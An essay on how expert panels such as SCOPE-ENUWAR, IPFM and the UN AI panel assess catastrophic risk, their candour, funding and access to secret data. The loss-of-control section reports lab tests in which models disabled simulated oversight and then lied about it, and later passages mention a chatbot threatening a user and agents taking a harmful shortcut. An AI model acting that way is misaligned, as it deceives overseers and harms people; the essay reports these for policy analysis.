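In the early 1980s several researchers calculated that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cool whole continents. The International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of national academies and scientific societies, asked its environmental committee, known as SCOPE, to assess the idea. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, took part in the project, SCOPE-ENUWAR. They published *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* in two volumes in 1985 and 1986.

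They concluded that hunger after a large nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions. Even a fairly small drop in temperature during the growing season can ruin a grain harvest, and the war would also cut off trade in food, fuel and fertiliser, so people could starve in countries where no bomb had fallen. This was a blunt message for governments that relied on the threat of nuclear war for their defence, and for neutral ones that expected to escape the worst.

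Some of the academies behind SCOPE-ENUWAR, above all the Soviet one, were close to the state, but no government delegates approved its text line by line. It is probably the best precedent for a catastrophic-risk panel run by scientists. The scientists described the consequences of a nuclear war plainly, but they did not estimate how likely one was, and they left policy to others.

Nuclear winter researchers could be plain about the consequences because they had physical models to answer a conditional question, which was how much a given amount of smoke in the atmosphere would cool the climate and affect crops. An AI panel could also ask conditional questions, such as whether people could shut down an agent that had copied itself to other computers. But it would not have equally good models to answer them, and ministers would still want to know how likely an agent was to copy itself in the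 first place.

The case also shows how an expert panel can end up assessing its own members' ideas. Richard Turco and Thomas Ackerman, who helped write the volume on atmospheric effects, had also helped propose the "nuclear winter" hypothesis in 1983. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that newer models predicted milder cooling. The warning about food held up better, because it didn't depend on the most extreme temperatures.

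### What the official AI bodies write about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. They also described laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.

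They write that expert opinion on the likelihood of catastrophe "varies greatly". Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. This is more open about disagreement than many official reports. But the writers don't say how many experts hold each view, so a reader can't tell whether experts are evenly split or only a few dissent.

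The report gives probabilities on other subjects. It cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. The report also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They range from a halt in progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. The report presents all four as plausible and doesn't rank them.

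Because the report makes no policy recommendations, its section on loss of control ends with dilemmas that a minister probably already knew about. Restricting AI in critical settings may reduce its benefits, and allowing it widely may increase the danger.

The UN Panel uses sharper wording in its preliminary report. It writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". It also writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow their instructions.

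In a statement issued by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at the launch, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. This was his own comment as a co-chair, not a finding of the panel. The report contains narrower statements that 40 people could broadly accept.

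Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel smoothed over its disagreements, although its mandate is to document them. They want it to set out competing views and state how confident it is in each conclusion. Even the IPCC, in an older version of its procedures, tells lead authors to identify "disparate views" that have significant scientific support.

The complaint is fair about loss of control, but the panel's members did better on economics. They report forecasts of AI's economic effect that differ by a factor of ten, and contrast American evidence of falling employment among young workers with Danish evidence of almost no effect. They also give the median forecast from a large survey of economists and other experts. They could have treated catastrophic risk the same way, since surveys of it exist too.

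Both official bodies are inconsistent about naming companies. The UN Panel names Anthropic's Mythos model when it discusses cyberattacks, but when it describes the suicide of a 14-year-old boy after conversations with a chatbot, it does not name the company behind the chatbot. Bengio and colleagues quote threats that "one leading general-purpose AI chatbot" made to a user, but do not identify the chatbot.

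Some of this caution may be for legal reasons, particularly where a case is before the courts. A non-governmental panel would have more reason to worry about lawsuits than the UN, which is immune from most of them. A small charity that accused a rich company of endangering the public would need strong evidence and competent legal help.

### Groups and individuals that are blunter

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index names every company it covers, and the institute tells each one what to improve. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on eight developers from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, using 35 indicators in six areas. Outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got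 a D or lower. No company got better than a D in "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that might threaten humanity.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has graded companies for the index and is also a senior adviser to the Safety Report. He can give a company a failing grade in the index, but the Safety Report gives no grades. Since the same expert works on both, the difference in candour in this case comes from the format rather than from his courage.

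Surveys provide the probabilities that the official bodies leave out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, which asked about AI's long-term effects. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

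Those answers are now three years old, and AI has changed enormously since then. But a minister can still learn from them that a large share of the field took the danger seriously well before today's agents existed, which the phrase "varies greatly" leaves out.

Individuals can be blunter still. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Neither official body has published anything like it. Christiano needed nobody's agreement, and if he is wrong, he will mainly damage his own reputation. A panel of 40 would have had to agree on "high", "takeover" and "three years", and might have settled on a sentence about uncertain timelines. But Christiano's statement is less precise than it sounds, because "high" could mean 15% to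 one listener and 60% to another.

| Source | Probability of catastrophe | Companies named | Disagreement shown | Action recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, February 2026 | No | Sometimes, without grades | Yes, but not how many experts hold each view | No |
| UN Panel, July 2026 | No | Sometimes, without grades | Little on loss of control, more on economics | Only in general terms |
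| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | No | Yes, each with a grade | Reviewers' grades averaged | Yes, for each company |
| Survey by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, as a spread of answers | No |

No source in the table does all four things. A non-governmental panel could do all four by combining a survey of experts with assessments of named companies and its own recommendations. The official bodies could also add survey results without breaking any rule against recommending policy.

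### Would a blunt panel simply be a worried one?

People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to volunteer for a panel that assesses that risk. Tucker and colleagues raise a version of this problem about the UN Panel, finding that its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. They argue, without questioning anyone's integrity, that readers can't tell whether the panel weighed the topics carefully or just reflected its membership.

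The problem would be worse for a private panel whose founders picked the members without an open call like the UN's.

A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much the selection of panelists can matter. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts on particular risks and superforecasters argued for months about threats to humanity. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The months of argument did little to bring the two groups closer together.

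This doesn't show which group was right. The experts may have chosen their field because they were already worried, or they may have known more about AI than the superforecasters did. But an organiser could change a panel's headline estimate almost eightfold just by choosing different members, even if every member answered honestly.

The survey by Grace and colleagues is a useful check because it drew on the wider field. Even in 2023, a panel could have called the risk too large to ignore and stayed well within mainstream opinion. To endorse Christiano's three-year warning, it would have had to go far beyond the typical answer and explain what had changed. The survey is an imperfect check because only about 15% of those invited responded, and people worried about the risk may have been more likely to respond.

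The selection of members can also make a panel too calm. Governments may prefer experts who won't embarrass them, and people with jobs or grants from AI companies have reasons to avoid conflict. Including both worried and unworried experts would help only if the panel published their separate views. If it averaged those views or looked for wording that everyone could sign, the members would probably settle on something like "varies greatly".

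### Are the numbers too precise?

Grades and percentages can look more exact than the evidence allows. Anthropic's C+ combines judgements about published policies, answers to a questionnaire and plans for systems that don't exist yet. A company could improve its grade by publishing more documents without making its models safer. A gap as wide as C+ to D probably reflects a real difference between companies, but one as narrow as C+ to C may just reflect who did the grading.

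The probability estimates are less reliable. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely the same outcome was to result specifically from a failure to control AI, and the median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so either the wording affected the answers or the two groups differed, and in both cases the 5% figure shouldn't be treated as a measurement of the risk.

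Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* why better risk estimates are hard to get. Engineers can estimate the chance of a nuclear accident by listing the ways a reactor can fail, giving each step a probability and combining the results. This works when they can identify most of the failures in advance, which they can't do for general-purpose AI because it does many different things in settings that nobody has fully mapped. There are few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios, and experts disagree about both how the scenarios would unfold and how likely they are.

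A panel could deal with part of this by giving ranges. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that produces bands of risk and records the assumptions behind them. For example, a panel might report that most of its members put the chance of losing control of AI within ten years between 1% and 20%, while two put it lower and three higher. It might also report what evidence would change their minds. This would be far from precise, but a minister could see from it how worried the experts were.

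If a panel gives no probability of an AI catastrophe, readers still have to assume one, and they may well assume that it is close to zero. When the IPCC excluded faster ice flow from its 2007 sea-level projections, many readers saw a range that stopped at 0.59 metres, and the warning beside it was easy to miss.

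## Who pays for these panels, and does the money shape the findings?

Funders clearly influence which subjects panels study, and often who studies them. There is much less evidence that they change what a panel concludes. That is only mildly reassuring, because a funder who has backed a topic and experts it likes has little reason to interfere with the text. The governmental and non-governmental panels also share some donors, so a non-governmental panel on AI wouldn't necessarily have more independent funding.

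### Four ways money can influence a panel

A funder can influence a panel's choice of topic by paying for a study of one danger and not another. It can influence the choice of experts, usually by backing an organiser whose contacts it already knows. It can also press the panel to reword its findings. Even if the funder has asked for nothing, a panel may censor itself when a grant is due for renewal.

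Some of these influences are easier to trace than others. Grant records show what a donor paid for, and membership lists show who served on the panel. Changes in wording show up only if somebody keeps the drafts. Self-censorship leaves almost no trace, since nobody writes the awkward sentence.

Cautious wording also has causes unrelated to money. Maria Ressa, the UN Panel's co-chair, told governments in June 2026 that 40 scientists who have to agree will "build toward the center". She called their report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to UN Transcripts' automatically generated record, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). But she also said that the members had felt the pull of governments and of a field that industry heavily funds, so a reader can't tell whether a cautious sentence in the report came from the need for consensus, from governments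 or from industry funding.

### Where the money comes from

| Body | Known sources | What the public can learn about amounts |
|---|---|---|
| IPFM | MacArthur Foundation and Carnegie Corporation, through Princeton | The founding grant, $2.2 million over five years |
| IPIE | Foundations, including Carnegie, Ford, Knight, Oak and Omidyar | Each funder's share, and the size of some grants |
| UN Panel | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, plus UN staff time | Nothing |
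| International AI Safety Report | UK government | Some contracts, including £720,000 to Mila |

The first funder of the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) had an openly political aim. Campbell's *Woodrow Wilson School awarded $2.2 million* reports that the MacArthur Foundation paid Princeton to create a panel that would support cuts in the world's stocks of fissile material. The announcement already named the two physicists who would lead it, Frank von Hippel and José Goldemberg, so the topic, policy goal and leaders all came with the first grant. IPFM later received Carnegie money as well, and MacArthur has since left the nuclear field.

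A donor's wish for smaller stockpiles doesn't give much reason to distrust the panel's tonnages. Such a donor might prefer a high estimate, which makes the danger look worse, or a low one, which makes disarmament look manageable. The panel also publishes its margins of error, and governments that know the true figures would be glad to correct its mistakes.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) describes itself as independent of national governments. According to its *Transparency & Accountability*, it has an outside audit every year and publishes each funder's share of its income. This is better disclosure than the UN Panel offers, although one caption refers to IPIE's three largest funders but lists four.

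The Ford Foundation's *General support for a new, global scientific panel* records a $700,000 grant to IPIE, running from April 2024 to March 2027. Ford approved it in March 2024 for assessments of the information environment "and algorithmic audits". IPIE formed its panel on AI audits that same month. Perhaps IPIE chose the topic because Ford was interested in it, or perhaps Ford backed a plan that IPIE already had. The grant record fits both explanations. IPIE plans its budgets five years ahead, but Ford's grant lasts three, so IPIE's managers must always be thinking about renewals.

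The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no budget of its own. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to give voluntarily, with their contributions made public. In the panel's preliminary report, the secretariat thanks three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund for cash and in-kind help, without which the panel could not have done its job. The fund belongs to the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The report gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much of the work the fund paid for.

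At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings like the one the members had held in Madrid. The request was sensible, since that meeting had plainly helped, but he was reporting to governments on AI and asking them for money in the same speech. The chair of a private panel would have the same conversation with a foundation, probably with no public record.

Salaries are another source of support. Oweke counts four UN Panel members at large US technology firms, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. That count leaves out Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank, a Russian bank that builds AI models, and Román Orús, who co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic. The panel works by broad consensus and settles little by voting, so a determined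 minority can probably soften a sentence, even though four members can't outvote the other 36. Members from industry can also correct mistakes that academics would miss.

The Safety Report depends on one government. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the UK announced it would give Mila the £720,000 contract without competition, citing the institute's relationship with Bengio as chair. The writers needed an employer that would let them answer to the chair, and Mila could do that. Officials assessed the conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but when a minister was asked in the House of Lords to publish the assessment or a summary, the minister did not agree. Kahl also found that Bengio's last documented term as chair ended on 31 March 2026, with no public sign of a renewal.

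### What sponsorship does to drug research

The best evidence that money biases findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Cochrane network of medical researchers, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
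|---|---|---|---|
| Results favourable on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favourable overall | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results favourable on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be of much use.

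The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard quality checks, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias therefore probably comes from decisions that those checks miss. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Its researchers can also draw a favorable conclusion from a mediocre result, as the last row of the table suggests.

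Some of the difference may not be due to bias, because companies have good reasons to run trials of drugs they already expect to work. Lundh and colleagues could not randomly assign sponsors to studies.

The finding applies most directly to an AI company that pays for an assessment of its own model. It applies less well to foundations. Carnegie has no uranium business and Ford has no social media business, so neither earns more from one panel conclusion than another. But people at a foundation have beliefs, its staff have staked their careers on a programme, and its board likes to hear that the money mattered. Those could bias a panel too, but no comparable body of studies measures by how much, and the 1.27 should not be used as an estimate.

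The drug studies still help show where to look for donor influence on a panel. A reader can check which dangers the panel left out and whether its summary is more alarming or more reassuring than its chapters, since checking the footnotes will reveal little about that influence.

### The FrontierMath case

An example from AI involves Epoch AI, one of the groups whose data official assessors use. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of new, very hard problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch did not acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark in its paper until after this announcement.

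Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. After a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong complained in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors, and that not telling them had been a mistake. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them.

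Epoch explained the terms more fully later that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025). OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. Epoch was preparing a separate set of 50 and would give OpenAI the questions but not the answers, so that outsiders could check whether OpenAI's models were really solving them.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. Several harmless differences could explain the low score: OpenAI had used more computing power for its own test, the released model was a different version, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers.

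Some evidence also suggests that access did not drive the later scores. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a new record of about 38% on the main set of problems, although Google had no deal like OpenAI's. The UN Panel's chart of progress on FrontierMath is therefore probably accurate for the field as a whole, even if a comparison between OpenAI and a single rival deserves some suspicion.

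OpenAI's money mainly harmed other people's ability to judge the result. For about a month, readers who saw o3's 25% score had to take the company's word for it, without knowing that the company owned the benchmark. A dated funding disclosure in the first version of the paper would have prevented most of the trouble, but Epoch had signed a contract that forbade it. A panel that needs access to a company's models may face similar terms.

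### Does safety money exaggerate catastrophe?

A private panel on catastrophic AI risk would probably seek money from a very small group of funders. Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and giving, estimated in December 2024 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, advises them on where to give. It has made grants to Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so even a panel that took no money from Moskovitz could rely on evidence he had paid for.

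Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so this isn't quite like Ford and social media. The UN Panel has faced a related problem. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after an investigation into the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are hard to interpret, because someone who financed an AI company might want it to prosper, or might have given the money out of fear of what less careful companies would build.

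Critics say that this money steers attention towards catastrophe and away from harms that people already suffer. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Salvaggio (2026) makes a related complaint about blame in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objecting that the UN Panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, and warning that policies based on its report will overlook them too.

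In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar argument about the panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach. They ask why the panel chose an incident with AI agents for its first brief and treated it as a loss of control. They argue that the agents did what their builders had set them up to do. The company gave them a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so a harmful shortcut was the obvious result. On this view, liability for careless companies would be reason enough to act, whatever one thinks about extinction.

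The critics are right that the choice of topic matters and that "the agent did it" is a convenient story for a company. But the brief does discuss liability and insurance, and it also says that no reliable estimate of the likelihood of the worst outcomes exists. Carelessness and loss of control are not obviously rival explanations, since a company can be careless with a system that is also hard to control. That combination seems the most worrying. The critics offer no evidence that a donor asked for the topic.

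Many donors give to AI safety because they were already worried about AI, so the funding may be a result of the concern rather than its cause. The 2023 survey also found the concern across the wider field, so it isn't confined to people whom safety donors pay. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about expert panels, which have a limited number of pages and meetings, so a chapter on one danger does displace a chapter on another.

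Bengio told governments that the UN Panel's members had picked seven themes together and then ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Most of the themes cover subjects such as health, jobs, human rights and children, which is not what a donor who wanted a report about extinction would have chosen.

Safety donors have probably increased the amount of research on catastrophic AI risk, since that is what they paid for. Whether there is now too much of it depends on how large the risk is, which funding records don't show. A non-governmental panel set up to study catastrophe would have its topic fixed from the start, so its existence would be no evidence that catastrophe deserves more attention than anything else.

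### Declaring interests, and what that misses

Tucker and colleagues' earlier case against the UN Panel was mainly about procedure. They criticise the panel for leaving its declarations of interest unpublished and for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions. They say this is not evidence of capture. They also point out that the panel warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms while depending on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

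Members of the UN Panel have disclosed their interests to the UN and promised, as UN "experts on mission", to take no instructions from any government or other source. Kahl writes that the UN assessed the declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal, where a member steps aside from a decision. Outsiders can't see the declarations, the assessment or the remedies. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a committee review them. They want the UN Panel to follow the medicines agency.

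Expert panels should disclose their members' conflicts of interest, which would take little effort. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers expert panels set up by the world's science academies, warns that accusations of bias can undermine even a competent panel. But a disclosure form records shares and contracts much better than friendships or hopes of a job at an AI company. In a small enough field, everyone has something to declare. Tucker and colleagues disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that proposed the panel. The magazine that published their criticism of Omidyar's role has taken Omidyar money, which it disclosed beneath the article, so in this instance at least, the grant did not prevent criticism of the funder.

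Recusal works best when a decision affects one company. If a drug regulator is voting on a new pill, a member with shares in the manufacturer can leave the room. A finding that nobody can reliably control advanced AI agents affects every AI company, so the member from Microsoft would have to leave for most of the meeting. Recusal would be easier for a brief about a single firm's model.

Cases where one person holds several roles are harder to judge. Bengio advises the UK's The Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. LawZero, the non-profit he founded, has a grant from the fund of up to £697,756 over 21 months. A minister told the House of Lords that the fund's advisers do not help choose who gets grants, but did not address a question about their declarations and recusals. Kahl argues that each institution checks its own decision, and that none has shown it looked at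 how the roles fit together. He says he is not accusing Bengio of anything.

Tucker and colleagues also propose pooling the UN Panel's money so that no donor can tie its gift to a particular output. This would help protect a brief that a donor government dislikes. But a pool's independence still depends on who contributes. The Alignment Project, for example, combines money from British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropies with money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A donor that supplies most of a pool can also still threaten to leave.

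They would also separate the scientists from the UN's digital office, which coordinates the secretariat and has its own policy aims. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted that office to run the secretariat alone, because UN agencies compete for donors and mandates. The office's staff now also handle the panel's fundraising.

A panel could refuse company money. The European Union's scientific panel under its AI Act goes further and excludes anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one. Such a rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and a new panel should adopt some version of it. But it still allows gifts in kind, such as free access to models, and doesn't cover money from philanthropists whose fortunes are in technology shares. It also excludes the people who know most about how the systems work.

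### Taking money from both sides

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry set up the Health Effects Institute to study air pollution, because neither trusted the other's studies of exhaust fumes. The agency and vehicle makers each pay about half of the core budget. The first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor President Nixon had fired. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes the findings whichever side they help, and it takes no position on policy.

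The institute faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had found that people in cities with more fine soot died earlier, and the agency used them to justify a strict new standard in 1997. Industry groups attacked the studies and demanded the raw data, which contained private medical information. Harvard, which had run one of the studies, asked the institute to arrange an independent check. A team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski audited the records and tried many other ways of analysing them. It reported in 2000 that the original findings largely held up, although half of the institute's core money came from an industry that would have preferred a different answer.

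This is the best evidence here that a panel can take company money and still report an unwelcome finding. But the arrangement relied on the two funders wanting opposite things. A regulator wanted to limit exhaust and manufacturers wanted to avoid the cost, so bias toward either would have angered the other. With AI, a government that wants its own companies to beat foreign ones may be on their side. If it split a panel's funding with them, both funders would then have the same reason to prefer a reassuring report.

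The car industry also has many manufacturers, none of which could bankrupt the institute on its own, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. Krewski's team had death records to recheck, so a sceptic could see where an analysis went wrong. A panel judging the chance of an AI catastrophe would have no such records, which would make it much harder to prove that money didn't influence the answer.

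## Can outside experts assess what companies and governments keep secret?

The team that rechecked the soot studies could settle that dispute because Harvard let it see the raw records. A few companies hold much of the evidence on catastrophic AI risk, and governments hold some of it. Outsiders can estimate the size of some secret things and count how much others withhold. But they can seldom tell how a company trained its newest model, or what the model does on the company's own computers, unless they have the company's permission or a legal right to look. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel can force a company to open its files, so a non-governmental panel would be at less of a disadvantage than one might expect.

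### Estimating a stockpile from outside

Governments closely guard information about their military stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, yet the International Panel on Fissile Materials publishes a figure for each country. It starts from official declarations where they exist. The United States and Britain have declared their military plutonium and, for certain past years, all their highly enriched uranium. For most other military stocks, the panel estimates how much a country could have made and subtracts what it has since used in tests, lost in waste or diluted into reactor fuel.

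Physics limits what a plant can produce. A reactor of the kind that makes weapons plutonium yields very roughly one gram a day for each megawatt of heat, so anyone who knows its power and how often it ran can estimate its output. Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units, and a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200 of them. IPFM lists Pakistan's Kahuta plant at 15,000 to 45,000 units a year, enough for about 75 to 225 kilograms. The panel assumes an average of 25 kilograms per warhead, so that would be enough for three to nine warheads a year.

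Satellite images can narrow such ranges. The size of a reactor's cooling towers is a clue to its power, and vapour above them suggests the reactor is running. Images help less with centrifuges, which use little electricity and fit inside an ordinary-looking building.

The panel publishes margins of error with its estimates. For 2021, it estimated stocks of 140 ± 10 tons of plutonium for weapons and 1,335 ± 125 tons of highly enriched uranium. Nearly all of the uranium margin comes from Russia, whose stock is uncertain by about 120 tons. That is more highly enriched uranium than all countries except Russia and the United States own combined.

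At 25 kilograms a warhead, 125 tons is enough for 5,000 warheads. Whether such uncertain estimates are useful depends on what they are used for. IPFM concludes that the world's weapons plutonium would make about three times as many weapons as countries possess, and an error of 10 tons in 140 hardly affects that conclusion. The same estimates would be useless for checking that a country had not hidden enough material for fifty bombs.

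A margin of error can also be too narrow. In the same report, IPFM charted about 25 tons of military uranium for France with an uncertainty of 20%, or roughly 20 to 30 tons, but noted that a revised estimate suggested only 10 tons.

Governments occasionally publish numbers that allow a better check on outside estimates. In May 2010 the Pentagon disclosed that the US stockpile had contained 5,113 nuclear warheads the previous September. Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, who tracked arsenals for two American non-profits, had estimated about 5,100. This was impressive, though the United States is unusually open about its weapons budgets and had exchanged treaty data with Russia for years. The same month, Britain announced that its stockpile would not exceed 225 warheads. The usual outside estimate had been about 185, which was probably well off. Nobody has been able to check estimates for Russia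 or China in the same way.

The method also depends on governments continuing to publish. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, the world had about 1,240 tons of unirradiated highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025, and still had about 140 tons of plutonium in weapons or available for them. The uranium figure excludes irradiated material, so part of the drop from the earlier 1,335 tons may be a change in what the panel counts. China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium after 2016, when it declared 40.9 kilograms, so outsiders have had to guess the size of that stock since then.

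Researchers already make similar estimates for AI. Epoch AI estimates how much computing a company used to train a model from the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed the company achieved and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of capacity for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. Satellite images of data centres and their cooling equipment help researchers estimate the number of chips. A panel could therefore judge fairly well who can train a very large model.

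An outside panel could not work out how dangerous an AI model is from an estimate of the computing used to train it. A kilogram of plutonium is about as dangerous now as it was in 1966, but the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year because training methods improve. Nobody can calculate from a data centre's power supply whether a model could help someone design a virus or would resist being shut down.

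### Counting what others withhold

Zhanyun Wang, a scientist active in the International Panel on Chemical Pollution, helped count the chemicals whose identities are hidden from the public. In *Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution*, Wang, Walker and colleagues (2020) combined 22 official inventories from 19 countries and regions. They found more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use, about three times as many as earlier estimates. Companies had claimed the identities of over 50,000 of these as confidential, and up to 70,000 more were described too vaguely to identify.

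That is as much as a third of the total. The count doesn't show whether a particular secret chemical is poisonous, or even whether a company still makes it. But a legislator can see from it how much of the market no independent scientist can check, and industry would find the number hard to dispute because it comes from governments' own lists.

The closest equivalent for AI is an annual index from Stanford and other universities, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies, at around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM scoring highest.

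Some of the fall is hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original questions and that it also added companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable. The new questions probably account for some of Meta's drop from 60 to 31, but the drop is too large to attribute entirely to them without further evidence.

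The index also rewards openness that has little to do with catastrophic risk. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored far higher than the rest. On the part covering how companies build their models, the four in this group earned about five times as many points as the others, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM's customers presumably want to know where its training data came from, but few people worry about losing control of an IBM model. A panel on catastrophic risk would need a shorter, more targeted list of questions.

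Wang's team could count confidential chemicals because each one still has an entry in an official inventory. People assessing AI lack this advantage because no public register lists the models that companies use only internally.

### When the law gives outsiders access

Social media researchers have seen how quickly companies can end voluntary access. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to the interface academics used to collect posts. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on Facebook and Instagram. The International Panel on the Information Environment launched between the two events, so its subject became harder to observe just as it was starting work.

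European lawmakers tried to give researchers a legal right to data, so that access would not depend on companies' goodwill. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lets qualified researchers collect public data, and it lets "vetted" researchers request a platform's internal data to study risks to society, such as effects on elections or on children's health.

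To get internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest, discloses who pays for the work and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it asks the platform for the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator then decides whether to accept the objection, which is the main advantage over a contract.

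Researchers could not apply for platforms' internal data under the EU's Digital Services Act until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, three years after lawmakers adopted the act. That month the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data. In December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. A panel on AI that waited for a similar law would probably miss the chance to assess several generations of models.

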